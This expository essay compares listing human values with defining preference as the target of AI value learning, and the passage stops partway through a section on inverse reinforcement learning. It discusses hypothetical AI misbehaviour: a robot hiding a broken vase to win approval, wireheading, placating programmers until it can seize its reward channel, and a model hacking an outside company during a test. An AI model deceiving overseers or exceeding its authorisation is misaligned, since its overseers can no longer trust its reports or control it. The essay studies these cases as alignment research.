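# Defining preference instead of listing human values as the target of value learning

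## Listing values, learning values and defining preference

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue what people want. The system starts out uncertain about its goal and uses evidence to reduce that uncertainty, much as a new assistant learns what an employer cares about, instead of having a finished goal written in by its designer. *Value Learning*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, credits the proposal to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011).

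The designer of a value-learning system has to decide what the system is collecting evidence about. One strategy is to have it collect evidence about preferences. The designer states a general rule for what it means for any being, human or not, to prefer one outcome to another, and has the system apply that rule to the beings whose preferences ought to count. The designer therefore never has to write down what people care about. Some versions have the system learn these beings' preferences and act on them, while others only have it protect them.

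Here, a preference is a being's ranking of possible outcomes. The main dispute is over what makes a ranking the being's own rather than one an observer has read into its behaviour. Human values are the things people actually care about, in all their detail.

### One robot, three designs

Suppose a firm builds a robot to keep house for a retired teacher called Ruth. She keeps piles of old letters on her kitchen table, sleeps with the windows open in January, and would be upset if anyone moved the armchair by the stove. She has never told anybody most of this.

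The firm's engineers could write down what the robot should bring about: clean floors, clear surfaces, meals on time, nothing broken, nobody hurt. This approach, called direct specification, writes the content of human values into a system's goal. On its first morning the robot throws out the letters, because the list includes clear surfaces but doesn't mention letters. The engineers can add letters to the list, but it still doesn't cover the armchair. More ambitious goals raise the same difficulty. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and must therefore find a mathematical function that captures it. He notes that justice or freedom would raise similar issues. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider it implausible that anyone could write out an operator's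 full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. On one influential view, a single omission could lose nearly all the value at stake.

A clever enough robot might realise that Ruth wants her letters, but a robot that pursues the list has no reason to act on that knowledge. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compares this with humans who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. Understanding the process that made them does not change what they want. The designer therefore has to build the robot to pursue what Ruth wants, which requires some way of referring to what she wants.

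The engineers might instead drop the list and have Ruth give the robot a score from 0 to 10 every evening, so that it learns whatever behaviour earns high scores. One low score is enough to teach it about the letters. Then it breaks a vase. If it reports the accident, Ruth gives it a 4. If it hides the pieces, she notices nothing and gives it a 9. Training on her approval therefore favours hiding the pieces. A more capable robot could also enter the 10 itself. Soares expects a sufficiently intelligent system of this kind to behave as intended only until it can gain decisive control of its reward channel. Soares and Fallenstein think penalties for trying would not help much, because they give the system an incentive to deceive and placate its programmers until it no longer has to.

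*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a subtler use of approval. His "approval-directed" agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The robot would then have much less to gain from tampering with the evening score. But it could do only what Ruth would recognise as good. In Christiano's chess example, such an agent plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

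In the remaining design, the engineers give the robot a definition of preference instead of a list of values or a score to maximise. The definition is a general rule that takes a being's behaviour, mind or physical make-up and returns what the being prefers. The engineers also specify how to identify the preference-holders, the beings whose preferences the system is to learn or protect. The program does not mention letters, but the robot studies Ruth, applies the rule, and arrives at a ranking that puts the kitchen with the letters above the kitchen without them. If the rule is good, the robot gains nothing by hiding the broken vase, because Ruth's ranking of broken and unbroken vases does not depend on whether she knows about the accident.

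Defining preference does not settle whose preferences count. Ruth is an obvious candidate. Her cat and her neighbours, who hear the vacuum cleaner through the wall, are also candidates. Soares and Fallenstein write of the operators' preferences and add in a footnote that one might substitute those of all humans or all sapient creatures. Soares also lists children, animals, future people and past people as doubtful cases, which he leaves to philosophy.

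### Utility functions, policies and description length

To compare such designs precisely, researchers translate preferences into numbers. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Ruth's might assign 10 to a clean kitchen with the letters in place, 6 to a dirty kitchen with the letters, and −50 to a clean kitchen without them. The numbers represent how strongly she prefers one outcome to another, as well as the order of her preferences. The gap between 6 and −50 is fourteen times the gap between 10 and 6, so the robot should not risk the letters for a cleaner table unless the risk is very small.

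A policy is a full description of what an agent does in every situation it could meet. Part of the robot's policy might be to turn down the heat and then open the door if the doorbell rings while soup is on the stove. Ruth has a policy too, although nobody has written it out. People sometimes fail to get what they want, so a person's policy can differ from the one that would best satisfy their utility function. Ruth may prefer to keep every letter and still carelessly put one in the recycling.

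The description length of a thing, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have a short description because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. The engineers' list for Ruth is more like the record of coin tosses, and a second customer would need a second list. A definition of preference need not grow as customers are added, because the detail comes from the customers. Much of the strategy's appeal is the hope that such a definition is short.

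### Dewey's value learner

Dewey began from reinforcement learning, the method behind Ruth's evening scores, in which a system learns to act in ways that bring it more numerical reward. He argued that in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. But people want a clean kitchen, and the reward was supposed to be a sign that they have one. A very capable reward-maximiser would therefore often act against its makers' aims. In an extreme form of this, called wireheading, the agent interferes with the source of its reward so that the reward stays high whatever happens in the world.

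His replacement keeps most of the machinery and changes what the agent adds up. The agent has an interaction history $h$, the record of everything it has observed and done since it was switched on. It also has a pool of candidate utility functions, each of which assigns a number to any complete history. And it has a rule $P(U \mid h)$ for how probable it is, after history $h$, that candidate $U$ is the right one. The value of a possible future history is then

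$$V(h) = \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

In words: go through the candidates, take the number that each assigns to this future, multiply it by the probability that the candidate would have if this future came about, and add up the results. To choose an action $a$, the agent considers every history that could follow, weights its value by the chance that the action leads there, and picks the action with the largest total:

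$$\text{best action} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid a)\, V(h).$$

The only formal difference between this agent and an ordinary reward-maximiser is that the reward-maximiser uses the sum of rewards in place of $V(h)$.

Under Dewey's rule, the agent weighs an action's value under each candidate by that candidate's probability. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that Ruth's letters are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 1, and a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that she treasures them, in which case throwing them out is worth −100. Leaving them alone is worth 0 either way. Throwing them out then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1, so the robot leaves them alone, whereas a robot that acted only on the more likely hypothesis would throw them out.

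The same sum exposes a weakness, because a utility function has no natural scale. Dividing all the numbers in the second hypothesis by 100 leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, including those over gambles, but the total becomes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the letters go in the bin. Someone has to put the candidates on a common scale, and the formula doesn't determine how. Soares mentions early work on toy models of agents unsure which utility function is the true one, and remarks that the problem strongly resembles aggregating votes.

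### The drone that does not know where its owner is

The essay *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the rule with a drone that must bring its owner a sandwich. The drone considers it equally likely that the owner is at home or at work, and it can ask which. Suppose the pool contains two candidates. $U_H$ gives 1 to a history in which the sandwich arrives at the home and 0 otherwise, and $U_W$ does the same for the workplace. Asking subtracts 0.1 under both.

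If the drone flies home without asking, it learns nothing, so each candidate's probability stays at 0.5. Flying home is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and flying to the workplace is worth the same.

Now suppose the drone asks first. The answer is "home" with probability one half. Then $P(U_H \mid h)$ rises to 1, the drone flies home, and the history is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The answer is "work" with probability one half, and by the same reasoning that history is also worth 0.9. Asking is therefore worth 0.9, well above 0.5, so the drone asks. Hearing "home" breaks the tie between the destinations, since flying home is then worth 0.9 and flying to the workplace −0.1.

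Whether asking helps depends on which probabilities the drone uses to judge the future. If it judged each future by its current weights, one half for each candidate, any delivery to either place would score 0.5 and asking would only lower the score.

| Plan | Value by the drone's present weights | Value by Dewey's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fly home without asking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fly to the workplace without asking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
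| Ask, then fly where the answer points | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A drone that chose by the middle column would never ask. Dewey's formula avoids this because it uses the probability $P(U \mid h)$, where $h$ is the future history, including the answer. The answer doesn't have to be certain. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, asking is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, after deducting 0.1 for asking. With that deduction, asking is better than not asking as long as the answer is right more than 60 per cent of the time.

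No real machine could run the rule in full, since it would have to consider every possible future. *Value learners & wireheading* describes a problem with the obvious shortcut, which is to look only a fixed number of steps ahead. An agent that cares only about the next ten steps would want its successor, one step later, to care about the nine that remain and ignore the new tenth. If it can modify itself, it will make that change, and its horizon will shrink with each step. This is an obstacle to building a value learner, but it doesn't affect whether the learner has the right target.

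### Where the definition has to go

*Value learners & wireheading* also points out that $V(h)$ in Dewey's formula is itself a utility function, since it takes a history and returns a number. The value learner is therefore still an agent with one fixed utility function, $V$, which is built from other utility functions. Whatever is good or bad about its goal must come from what the designer put into $V$, namely the pool of candidates and the rule $P(U \mid h)$.

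Dewey wrote that his agents can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function "so long as we provide them with an idea of ..." about it. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 21* said that a complete specification of how to evaluate the evidence seems hard to get right, and that nobody has shown that the pool of candidate utility functions would contain an adequate one.

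Bostrom's version of the proposal, as the same guide summarises it, makes it easier to see what is missing. The agent has probabilities over possible worlds and, for each world, probabilities over which values would be correct in it. If $w$ stands for a complete description of a world, the history in it included, the rule splits in two:

$$P(U \mid h) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid h)\, P(U \mid w).$$

Estimating $P(w \mid h)$ is ordinary inquiry into facts, and a better reasoner will do it better. The other term, $P(U \mid w)$, takes a complete description of a world, including all the beings in it, and returns the utility function that the agent should serve. No observation of the world can supply this term, because $w$ already contains every fact. The definition of preference and the choice of preference-holders are part of $P(U \mid w)$.

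The drone's design already contained an implicit definition of this kind. Its two worlds were "owner at home" and "owner at work", and its designer had assumed, uncontroversially, that a person who orders a sandwich prefers to receive it where she is. The definition matters more for a customer who orders a pastry every morning but has written to the company that she is trying to give them up. The probability that she prefers a delivery today might be 0.95 if her orders count as the evidence, and 0.2 if her considered statements do. Two drones with the same formula and the same history could therefore act differently, one delivering and the other staying put. Another month of orders and letters would not resolve the difference, because it comes from whether her preference is defined by what she does or by what she writes.

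The contrast between a reward-maximiser and a value learner also depends on this term. *Superintelligence 21* describes an owner who calls some of an AI's actions "friendly". A reward-maximiser would try to hear the word as often as possible. A value learner would treat the word as evidence of something hidden, so tricking the owner into saying it would only make the evidence less reliable. One commenter objected that the owner's words label the examples, so "make the owner say it" fits the data just as well as the intended lesson, and the machine cannot tell them apart. The reply was that the two can be told apart if the AI's model contains a further thing that the word usually indicates. Both claims seem right to me about the systems they describe, which differ in whether the designer has supplied such a model.

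Researchers have since tried particular ways of filling the gap. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) brings reward back, this time as evidence. The agent has a prior probability $C(u)$ for each candidate $u$, and when it observes reward $r$ in state $s$ it updates by

$$C(u \mid s, r) \propto C(u)\, [\,u(s) = r\,],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the equation holds and 0 if it does not. Every candidate that would have given that state a different number drops out. An agent that does not know which chess positions are good could learn it this way. But the bracket contains a claim about preference, that the reward equals the true utility of the state, and on the evening of the hidden vase the claim is false. Ruth's 9 would eliminate all the candidates that object to broken vases. The paper accordingly distinguishes the reward an agent observes, which may be deluded,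 from an "inner" reward that is more informative about the true utility function. A learner may also gain by influencing the evidence it will later learn from, the danger that Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, set out to analyse.

Soares describes the missing part as a set of explicit rules for extracting the operator's preferences from a model of the operator. A year later, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) surveyed the existing proposals and judged that none had satisfactorily defined human values.

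In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah separates the problem of defining the behaviour we would want from an AI system from the problem of computing it. For the definition, he allows hopelessly impractical means, such as unlimited computing power and data on how a person would react in any simulated situation, including ones with false memories. A definition that fails even with these resources will hardly do better in practice. A commenter on the essay doubted that any definition would succeed, arguing that the seemingly simple instruction to learn from human data still requires someone to specify what counts as a human, how to treat a human who is inconsistent, and how to interpret what goes on inside a brain. The system could not look up any of these as facts, according to the commenter.

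Proposed definitions of preference fall into four kinds. The first defines a being's preference as the ranking that its choices reveal when interpreted correctly. The second places preference in mental states, such as the feelings a person attaches to the things she thinks about. The third defines a person's preference as what she would want if she knew more and had longer to think. The fourth starts from physics and treats a being as a program that some part of the world is running, and its preference as the utility function that the program pursues.

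## The case for a short definition

All four kinds of definition depend on the same argument about length. Human values contain too much detail for anyone to write down, and leaving one item off a list can lead to very bad results. But "agent" and "preference" are general notions and may have short descriptions. The detail of human values already exists in the people who hold them, so designers need to write only a definition of preference and a pointer to those people. The system can find the rest by studying them.

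### What the designers save

In *Complexity of value*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that there is "no simple and non-meta solution" to the question of what an AI should want. This leaves room for a simple meta solution, which is a rule for finding the goal rather than the goal itself. A definition of preference is such a rule. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay on AI systems that are uncertain about their goals, says that the shortest program that works out human values from all the available evidence is plausibly much shorter than the shortest program that states them outright. It adds that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for a program that works them out.

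Suppose that a full statement of what Ruth cares about takes 10,000,000 bits, the definition of preference takes 10,000, and a pointer picking her out takes 1,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real quantities. Engineers would have to supply 10,000,000 bits to list Ruth's values, but only 11,000 to define preference and point to her. Her values are no simpler under the second approach, so the robot still needs the 10,000,000 bits to serve her well, and it has to get nearly all of them from Ruth.

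In symbols, let $V$ be Ruth's utility function, $w$ a complete description of the world with her in it, $D$ the definition and $p$ the pointer. If the definition works, then $V = D(p, w)$, and

$$K(V \mid w) \le K(D) + K(p) + c.$$

Here $K(V \mid w)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $V$ given $w$ as input, and $c$ is a small constant for joining the parts. The right-hand side is about 11,000 bits. The inequality puts no such limit on $K(V)$, the description length of $V$ on its own.

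The missing bits have to come from somewhere. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model a designer who conveys her preferences to an agent in a message of $k$ bits. If $r^*$ is the reward function that represents her preferences and $\hat{r}$ is the one the agent ends up with, then

$$k \ge I(r^*; \hat{r}),$$

where $I(r^*; \hat{r})$, the mutual information, is the number of bits that $\hat{r}$ carries about $r^*$. They argue that a very capable agent behaves safely only if this number is impractically large. The bound applies to goals written in code and also to goals learned from people's choices, since the designer has to supply the record of choices too.

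The bound assumes that the agent's goal depends on the designer's preferences only through the message. Under that assumption, an 11,000-bit message would be far too short if Ruth's robot needed 8,000,000 bits of information about her preferences to be safe. But a robot that learns her preferences from Ruth herself has another source, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

### How much a missing item costs

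Yudkowsky uses a list from the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures value for their own sake to show how much detail values contain. The list includes pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. These often go together. For example, giving people a little more freedom tends to make them a little happier. But a very powerful system designed only to maximize happiness would have more effective methods than giving people freedom, such as making an enormous number of brains and setting each to maximum happiness.

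Even a single value on the list takes a lot of explaining. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer trying to teach an AI what "worthwhile happiness" is. The AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a convincing simulation. Each time, the programmer has to add a requirement, such as that friends should be real, that the AI could not have derived from the earlier answers.

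Yudkowsky's counting argument is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a tiny formula for human values, but it can't rule one out. Most 1,000-byte strings can't be described much more briefly, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. Descriptions of 990 bytes or less can cover fewer than one in $10^{23}$ of these strings (Yudkowsky gives a far more cautious figure, one in 1,024). But human values are not a random string, and something that looks complicated may still compress well, as English prose does.

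Yudkowsky thinks a nearly complete list of human values is often far worse than a complete one, which makes the length of the list matter more. An AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes that specify worthwhile happiness might produce none of the value, rather than 95 per cent, if the missing bytes required somebody to be conscious and experience the life described. His essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes a mind that has nearly all human values but doesn't get bored, so it would find one superb experience and replay it for ever. Another mind in the essay wants the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, and doesn't care whether it has done either. Each example removes a whole dimension of value, so they don't show that every small error is as bad, and Yudkowsky grants that some omissions would still leave something of value.

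Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when leaving something out of a robot's goal becomes harmful. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the robot's goal includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute outside its goal ends at its lowest possible value. This is because if one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its goal, and score higher, so its optimisation would not yet have converged.

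Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they give the system a goal that includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the quantities start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and none can fall below 0.

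| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Designers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

As the system keeps improving its own score, the designers gain for a while and then end up worse off than when they started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can exceed any limit if the neglected attributes can fall low enough and the possible states above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set. The second condition rules out cases where an unlimited gain in one attribute makes up for a collapse in another.

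Including an item that doesn't belong in the goal can also do damage. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), even a small reward for an intermediate step can make the agent stay at that step and never reach what the step was for. Similarly, Ruth's robot might keep buying groceries and never cook.

These results concern systems that optimise a fixed goal about outcomes as far as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that designers who revise the goal at regular intervals can end up better off. Marklund and colleagues find that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and still yields valuable outcomes. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI built to follow instructions safely can tolerate much more error, because its safety depends mainly on its motives for rejecting rogue actions and much less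 on ranking long-run outcomes correctly. The case against lists is therefore strong for a robot that rearranges the whole house to maximise a number, but much weaker for one that does as Ruth asks and then stops.

A short definition can also be fragile. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that programmers build to optimise human preferences instead of its own. It decides to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but is not quite sure what that colour is. If it did more research on people, it would learn the colour but still make paperclips, because the mistake is in the rule that tells it what to learn. A definition of 10,000 bits has fewer places for mistakes than a list of 10,000,000, and people could hope to check every line, but a single mistake could distort every ranking the definition returns.

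### Are "agent" and "preference" natural concepts?

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. One was that a goal based on what humanity would want on reflection is too complicated for designers to get right at the first attempt. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that a big part of the task, finding another agent and working out its values, is not complicated at all. She considers "agents" and "values" natural concepts that belong to the theory of how minds work, not just to how humans describe each other. She draws on a claim from Yudkowsky's own list, that a fairly simple core structure explains why complicated thinking machines work.

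Kosoy calls human goals a complex accident of evolution, but she expects the general relation between an agent and its goals to be simple. She hopes to state this relation mathematically and write it directly into an AI's design, although she admits that her own protocol for this has some complicated parts.

*Complexity of value* compares finding out facts with acting well. Yudkowsky thinks finding out facts has a simple core, which is roughly to prefer simple hypotheses and update on evidence. That is why brains that evolved to find fruit could also work out how the planets move. He thinks acting well has no such core, so a system trained to do right in some cases may go wrong in a new one. If Kosoy is right, working out what Ruth prefers is a matter of finding out facts, like working out how the planets move, however messy her preferences turn out to be.

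A participant in the discussion objected that people are barely agents, coherent enough to get things done and not much more. The participant compared them to a cat. Someone could find every part of the cat's brain that encodes a goal and still not know what a perfect world for the cat would be, or whether it would involve making the cat cleverer first. Kosoy doubted that the procedure applies to cats. About people, she answered that asking what a being wants makes sense only to the extent that it is an agent. A partly coherent being therefore has only partly defined preferences, and an AI needs to find them only as precisely as they are defined. For example, if Ruth chooses tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea, the AI can't be wrong about her favourite because she doesn't have one.

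This works for the drinks because Ruth would presumably put up with any of the three. Her critic had harder cases in mind, such as a person whose conflicting wishes would become coherent only after a long series of changes that she endorsed. *New year, new research agenda post*, a plan for research on value learning, describes a smoker whose behaviour is easy to predict if we assume he wants cigarettes. But he wants anyone who models him to treat the craving as an addiction, not a true preference. An observer could give him either of two consistent rankings, but he would object to one of them, so his inconsistency doesn't give the AI any extra room for error.

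The same plan takes the opposite view of preference from Kosoy's. It describes people as physical systems with no essence of value inside them, so finding their preferences always requires choosing how to model them. Its sketch of a value learner, which assumes unlimited computing power, starts with a huge variety of models that predict the world and include some account of what people value. Rules then score the models, for example by how well they predict, how simple they are, and whether they match examples people have labelled as good. More rules combine the models into a judgement about future states and actions. Finally, the system looks for preferences about the modelling itself, such as the smoker's, adjusts the rules to respect them a little better, and repeats the process. The plan leaves open how to choose most of these rules.

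On this view, preference is a human way of describing people, and a correct definition has to include whatever in human judgement distinguishes a craving from a wish. Such a definition could be long. In the invented numbers used earlier, a definition of 5,000,000 bits would save the engineers about half of their work, but if it took more than 10,000,000 bits, they would do better to write the list.

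Kosoy accepts that the natural concept and the human one can differ. Her critic imagined a mind that has more and less pleasant experiences but no machinery for choosing anything. Such a mind may want the pleasant ones in the human sense of the word, but Kosoy replied that it doesn't want anything in the natural sense. She would have an AI follow what people want in the natural sense, because people acting under ideal conditions would end up pursuing that anyway, and would build AI to pursue it. Someone who thinks a mind that can't choose can still be better or worse off will see excluding it as a serious drawback of the short definition. Either side seems unlikely to win the argument in general terms. The most convincing evidence for Kosoy would be a short definition that people recognised as correct when they saw its results.

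### Reading the detail out of people

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a person who wants his mother out of a dangerous building and wishes for her to be further from its centre. The wish could come true without her surviving, because it leaves out almost everything he cares about. What it leaves out is still somewhere in his head. A brain is finite, so some finite message describes every judgement its owner would make. Anyone who denies that people contain the facts about their own preferences more or less has to place preferences outside the physical world.

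A short program that uses this information can still be useless, because its length doesn't measure the computing power it needs or the harm it would do when run. Yudkowsky imagines a program that reruns whole evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it finds one that resembles humanity. Its description might be tiny, but it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power, and he considers what it would do to the discarded species morally unacceptable.

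People also contain more than their preferences. Ruth's brain holds the causes of both her considered and her careless choices, and a robot could not learn which of these causes count as preferences by observing her more, as with the customer who orders pastries. A proof about irrational agents shows that favouring the simplest explanation of her behaviour would not identify her preferences either.

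### The objection from trained models

GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, gives sensible answers to most ethical questions, though nobody wrote a definition of preference for it. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) concluded that specifying human values is easier than many researchers had thought. He was criticising Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He read their older work as describing two hard problems, which were producing an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person does, and getting an AI to care about maximising it.

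Barnett thought GPT-4 had gone a long way towards providing the function, and that people would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good and use the answers. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes. A commenter put his point in terms of length, saying that designers could now write a line of code that queries GPT about what is good, which takes very few bits. Such a line is probably shorter than any definition of preference.

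Another commenter answered that a program can also be very short if it just dials a random telephone number and asks whoever picks up, but that doesn't solve the problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the telephone is slow and doesn't know the context of the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system making the decision and share its information. They have a point, and it shows that brevity is not enough, since the quality of the answers and what the system does with them also matter.

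A designer who relies on a model of human writing implicitly defines people's preferences as, roughly, whatever they would write that they prefer. *New year, new research agenda post* objects that this treats people's values and the products of their thinking as the same thing. Such a system might reject the particular steps that lead to a cure for cancer, because people wouldn't know enough to endorse them. It would also make no allowance for people's irrationality when working out what they want. Barnett would presumably answer that he asked only for ordinary human judgement, and that a higher standard is unreasonable. He seems right about everyday tasks, but the higher standard matters for a system that optimises far beyond the situations people have written about.

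Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misunderstood the argument. He had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble modelling people. According to a later note at the head of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, his point about wishes concerns the complexity of what a system has to want. The robot that follows its list while knowing that Ruth wants her letters is an example. Training also corrects false beliefs more readily than wrong goals, because false beliefs lead to bad predictions, while a system with the wrong goal can predict just as well as one with the right goal.

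Barnett objected that he had never said MIRI expected understanding to be the hard part. Another participant asked how anyone could tell whether GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences or shares them. A third suggested that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, and that what matters is whether they would still do so under much more optimisation pressure.

Suppose that a capable model, during a cybersecurity test, breaks into an outside company's computers to find out how the scoring works, even though it would have answered correctly if asked whether its operators wanted this. A usable concept of what people want would not have been enough to keep it within its authorisation. Yudkowsky's distinction allows for such a case, and Barnett's argument is compatible with it, since he treated caring as a separate problem. But the case would not show that a definition of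 preference could have helped. Engineers with a perfect definition would still have to build a system that acts on it, and they might well have to rely on similar training.

Another comment under Barnett's essay connects this problem to description length. If a system already has a detailed model of the world, the relevant length is how much it takes to specify a goal given that model. "What Ruth prefers" may then be short, but so may "whatever makes Ruth give a high score", and training could produce either goal. A short definition has an advantage only if the wrong goals that would do equally well in training are longer.

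In a 2020 discussion, Rohin Shah agreed that researchers are confused about human values, but denied that they must clear up the confusion, or even have a framework for learning values, before they run an advanced AI. He said that he and his friends are all confused about human values, yet his friends are still more or less aligned with him, and that a superintelligent AI like them in this respect sounded broadly fine. The researcher he was arguing with expected that even a friend who became ten times as intelligent would do more harm than good, because greater ability would magnify small errors about what is good. Shah did not expect this. He also said he would judge an AI by more than its behaviour, for instance by what its training had rewarded and how it answered questions early in training, when people could still understand it. Their disagreement is again largely about fragility, but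 of an AI's motives rather than a written list.

*New year, new research agenda post* gives a practical reason for starting with the definition. If designers knew exactly what a system should learn about people, the system could learn most of it from the data it already uses to learn about the world, so a safe system would not have to fall far behind its competitors. The post gives a 50 per cent chance of superintelligent AI arriving between 2031 and 2049, and its plan depends on having that much time. If superintelligence were very close, the post would instead recommend trying to put humans in control and hoping for the best.

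## Preference as what choices reveal

An observer can see what people choose more easily than what they feel. Suppose Ruth goes to a bakery where rye and white bread cost the same, and buys the rye. In the 1930s and 1940s the economist Paul Samuelson built a theory of consumers on such choices. On his account, someone who takes one option when she could have had another for the same money reveals that she prefers the one she took. Her preference is the ranking that fits all her choices, and an observer can infer it without knowing what she was thinking.

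Such a ranking may not exist. If Ruth buys the white loaf next week from the same shelf at the same prices, no fixed ranking that puts one loaf strictly above the other fits both purchases. An economist can reply that her tastes changed, or that she picked up the wrong loaf. Either explanation reconciles the theory with the purchases, but the purchases aren't evidence for one explanation over the other.

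### From choices to a utility function

A utility function can represent any ranking of finitely many outcomes that is complete and transitive. Complete means that, given any two outcomes, Ruth prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitive means that if she prefers rye to white and white to brioche, she also prefers rye to brioche. The resulting numbers show only the order of her preferences, so Ruth's 10, 6 and −50 for her three kitchens could just as well be 3, 2 and 1. The robot couldn't use such numbers to decide how much risk to her letters is acceptable.

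In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that choices between gambles supply the missing information. Their theorem adds two conditions. Continuity requires that if Ruth ranks A above B and B above C, there is some gamble between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A. If her preferences among gambles meet all four conditions, then there is a utility function $U$ such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The only other functions that represent her preferences in this way are

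$$U'(x) = a\,U(x) + b, \qquad a > 0.$$

To find $U$ for Ruth, we assign a utility of 1 to the best kitchen (clean, with the letters) and 0 to the worst (clean, without them). We then offer her a choice between a certain outcome, the dirty kitchen with the letters, and a gamble that yields the best kitchen with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. If she is indifferent when $p$ is 14/15, the dirty kitchen has a utility of 14/15. Multiplying these utilities by 60 and subtracting 50 gives the familiar 10, 6 and −50.

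Since $a$ can be any positive number and $b$ any number, choices determine the ratios between Ruth's preferences but not their overall size. Observing more of Ruth's choices would therefore not supply the common scale that Dewey's sum needs. The theorem also applies only to someone who meets its conditions, and experiments on preference reversal suggest that people often don't.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

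Most of what Ruth does is part of a sequence in which each action affects what she can do next. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave a computational method for behaviour of this kind. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy, such as Ruth's, and searches for a reward function that the policy maximises.

The usual model of the problem has states, actions and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. A reward function $R$ gives a number to each step from a state $s$ by an action $a$ to a next state $s'$. The value of a whole sequence is

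$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected $G$. Ng and Russell worked out the set of all reward functions that make an observed policy optimal.

The set of rewards that fit Ruth's behaviour is always too large. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything she might do. Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to choose among the rewards that fit. They preferred rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin, and, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they added an adjustable penalty to favour rewards that are zero in all but a few states. They acknowledged that other selection rules might also be useful.

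Their method also assumed that the person being observed acts optimally. Later researchers allowed for mistakes. The most common way to do so, known as Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^{*}(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. If $\beta$ is 1 and the person has two actions whose $Q^{*}$ values differ by 2, they take the better one about 88 per cent of the time.

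Boltzmann rationality allows for random slips, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose Ruth plays chess and almost always overlooks attacks by knights. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that she likes losing pieces to knights, because she loses them too often for random error to explain.

### One losing move, five explanations

In one game against her grandson, Ruth moves her queen to a square where his knight can take it, and loses. The robot has been watching, and is meant to find out what she wants before it offers help.

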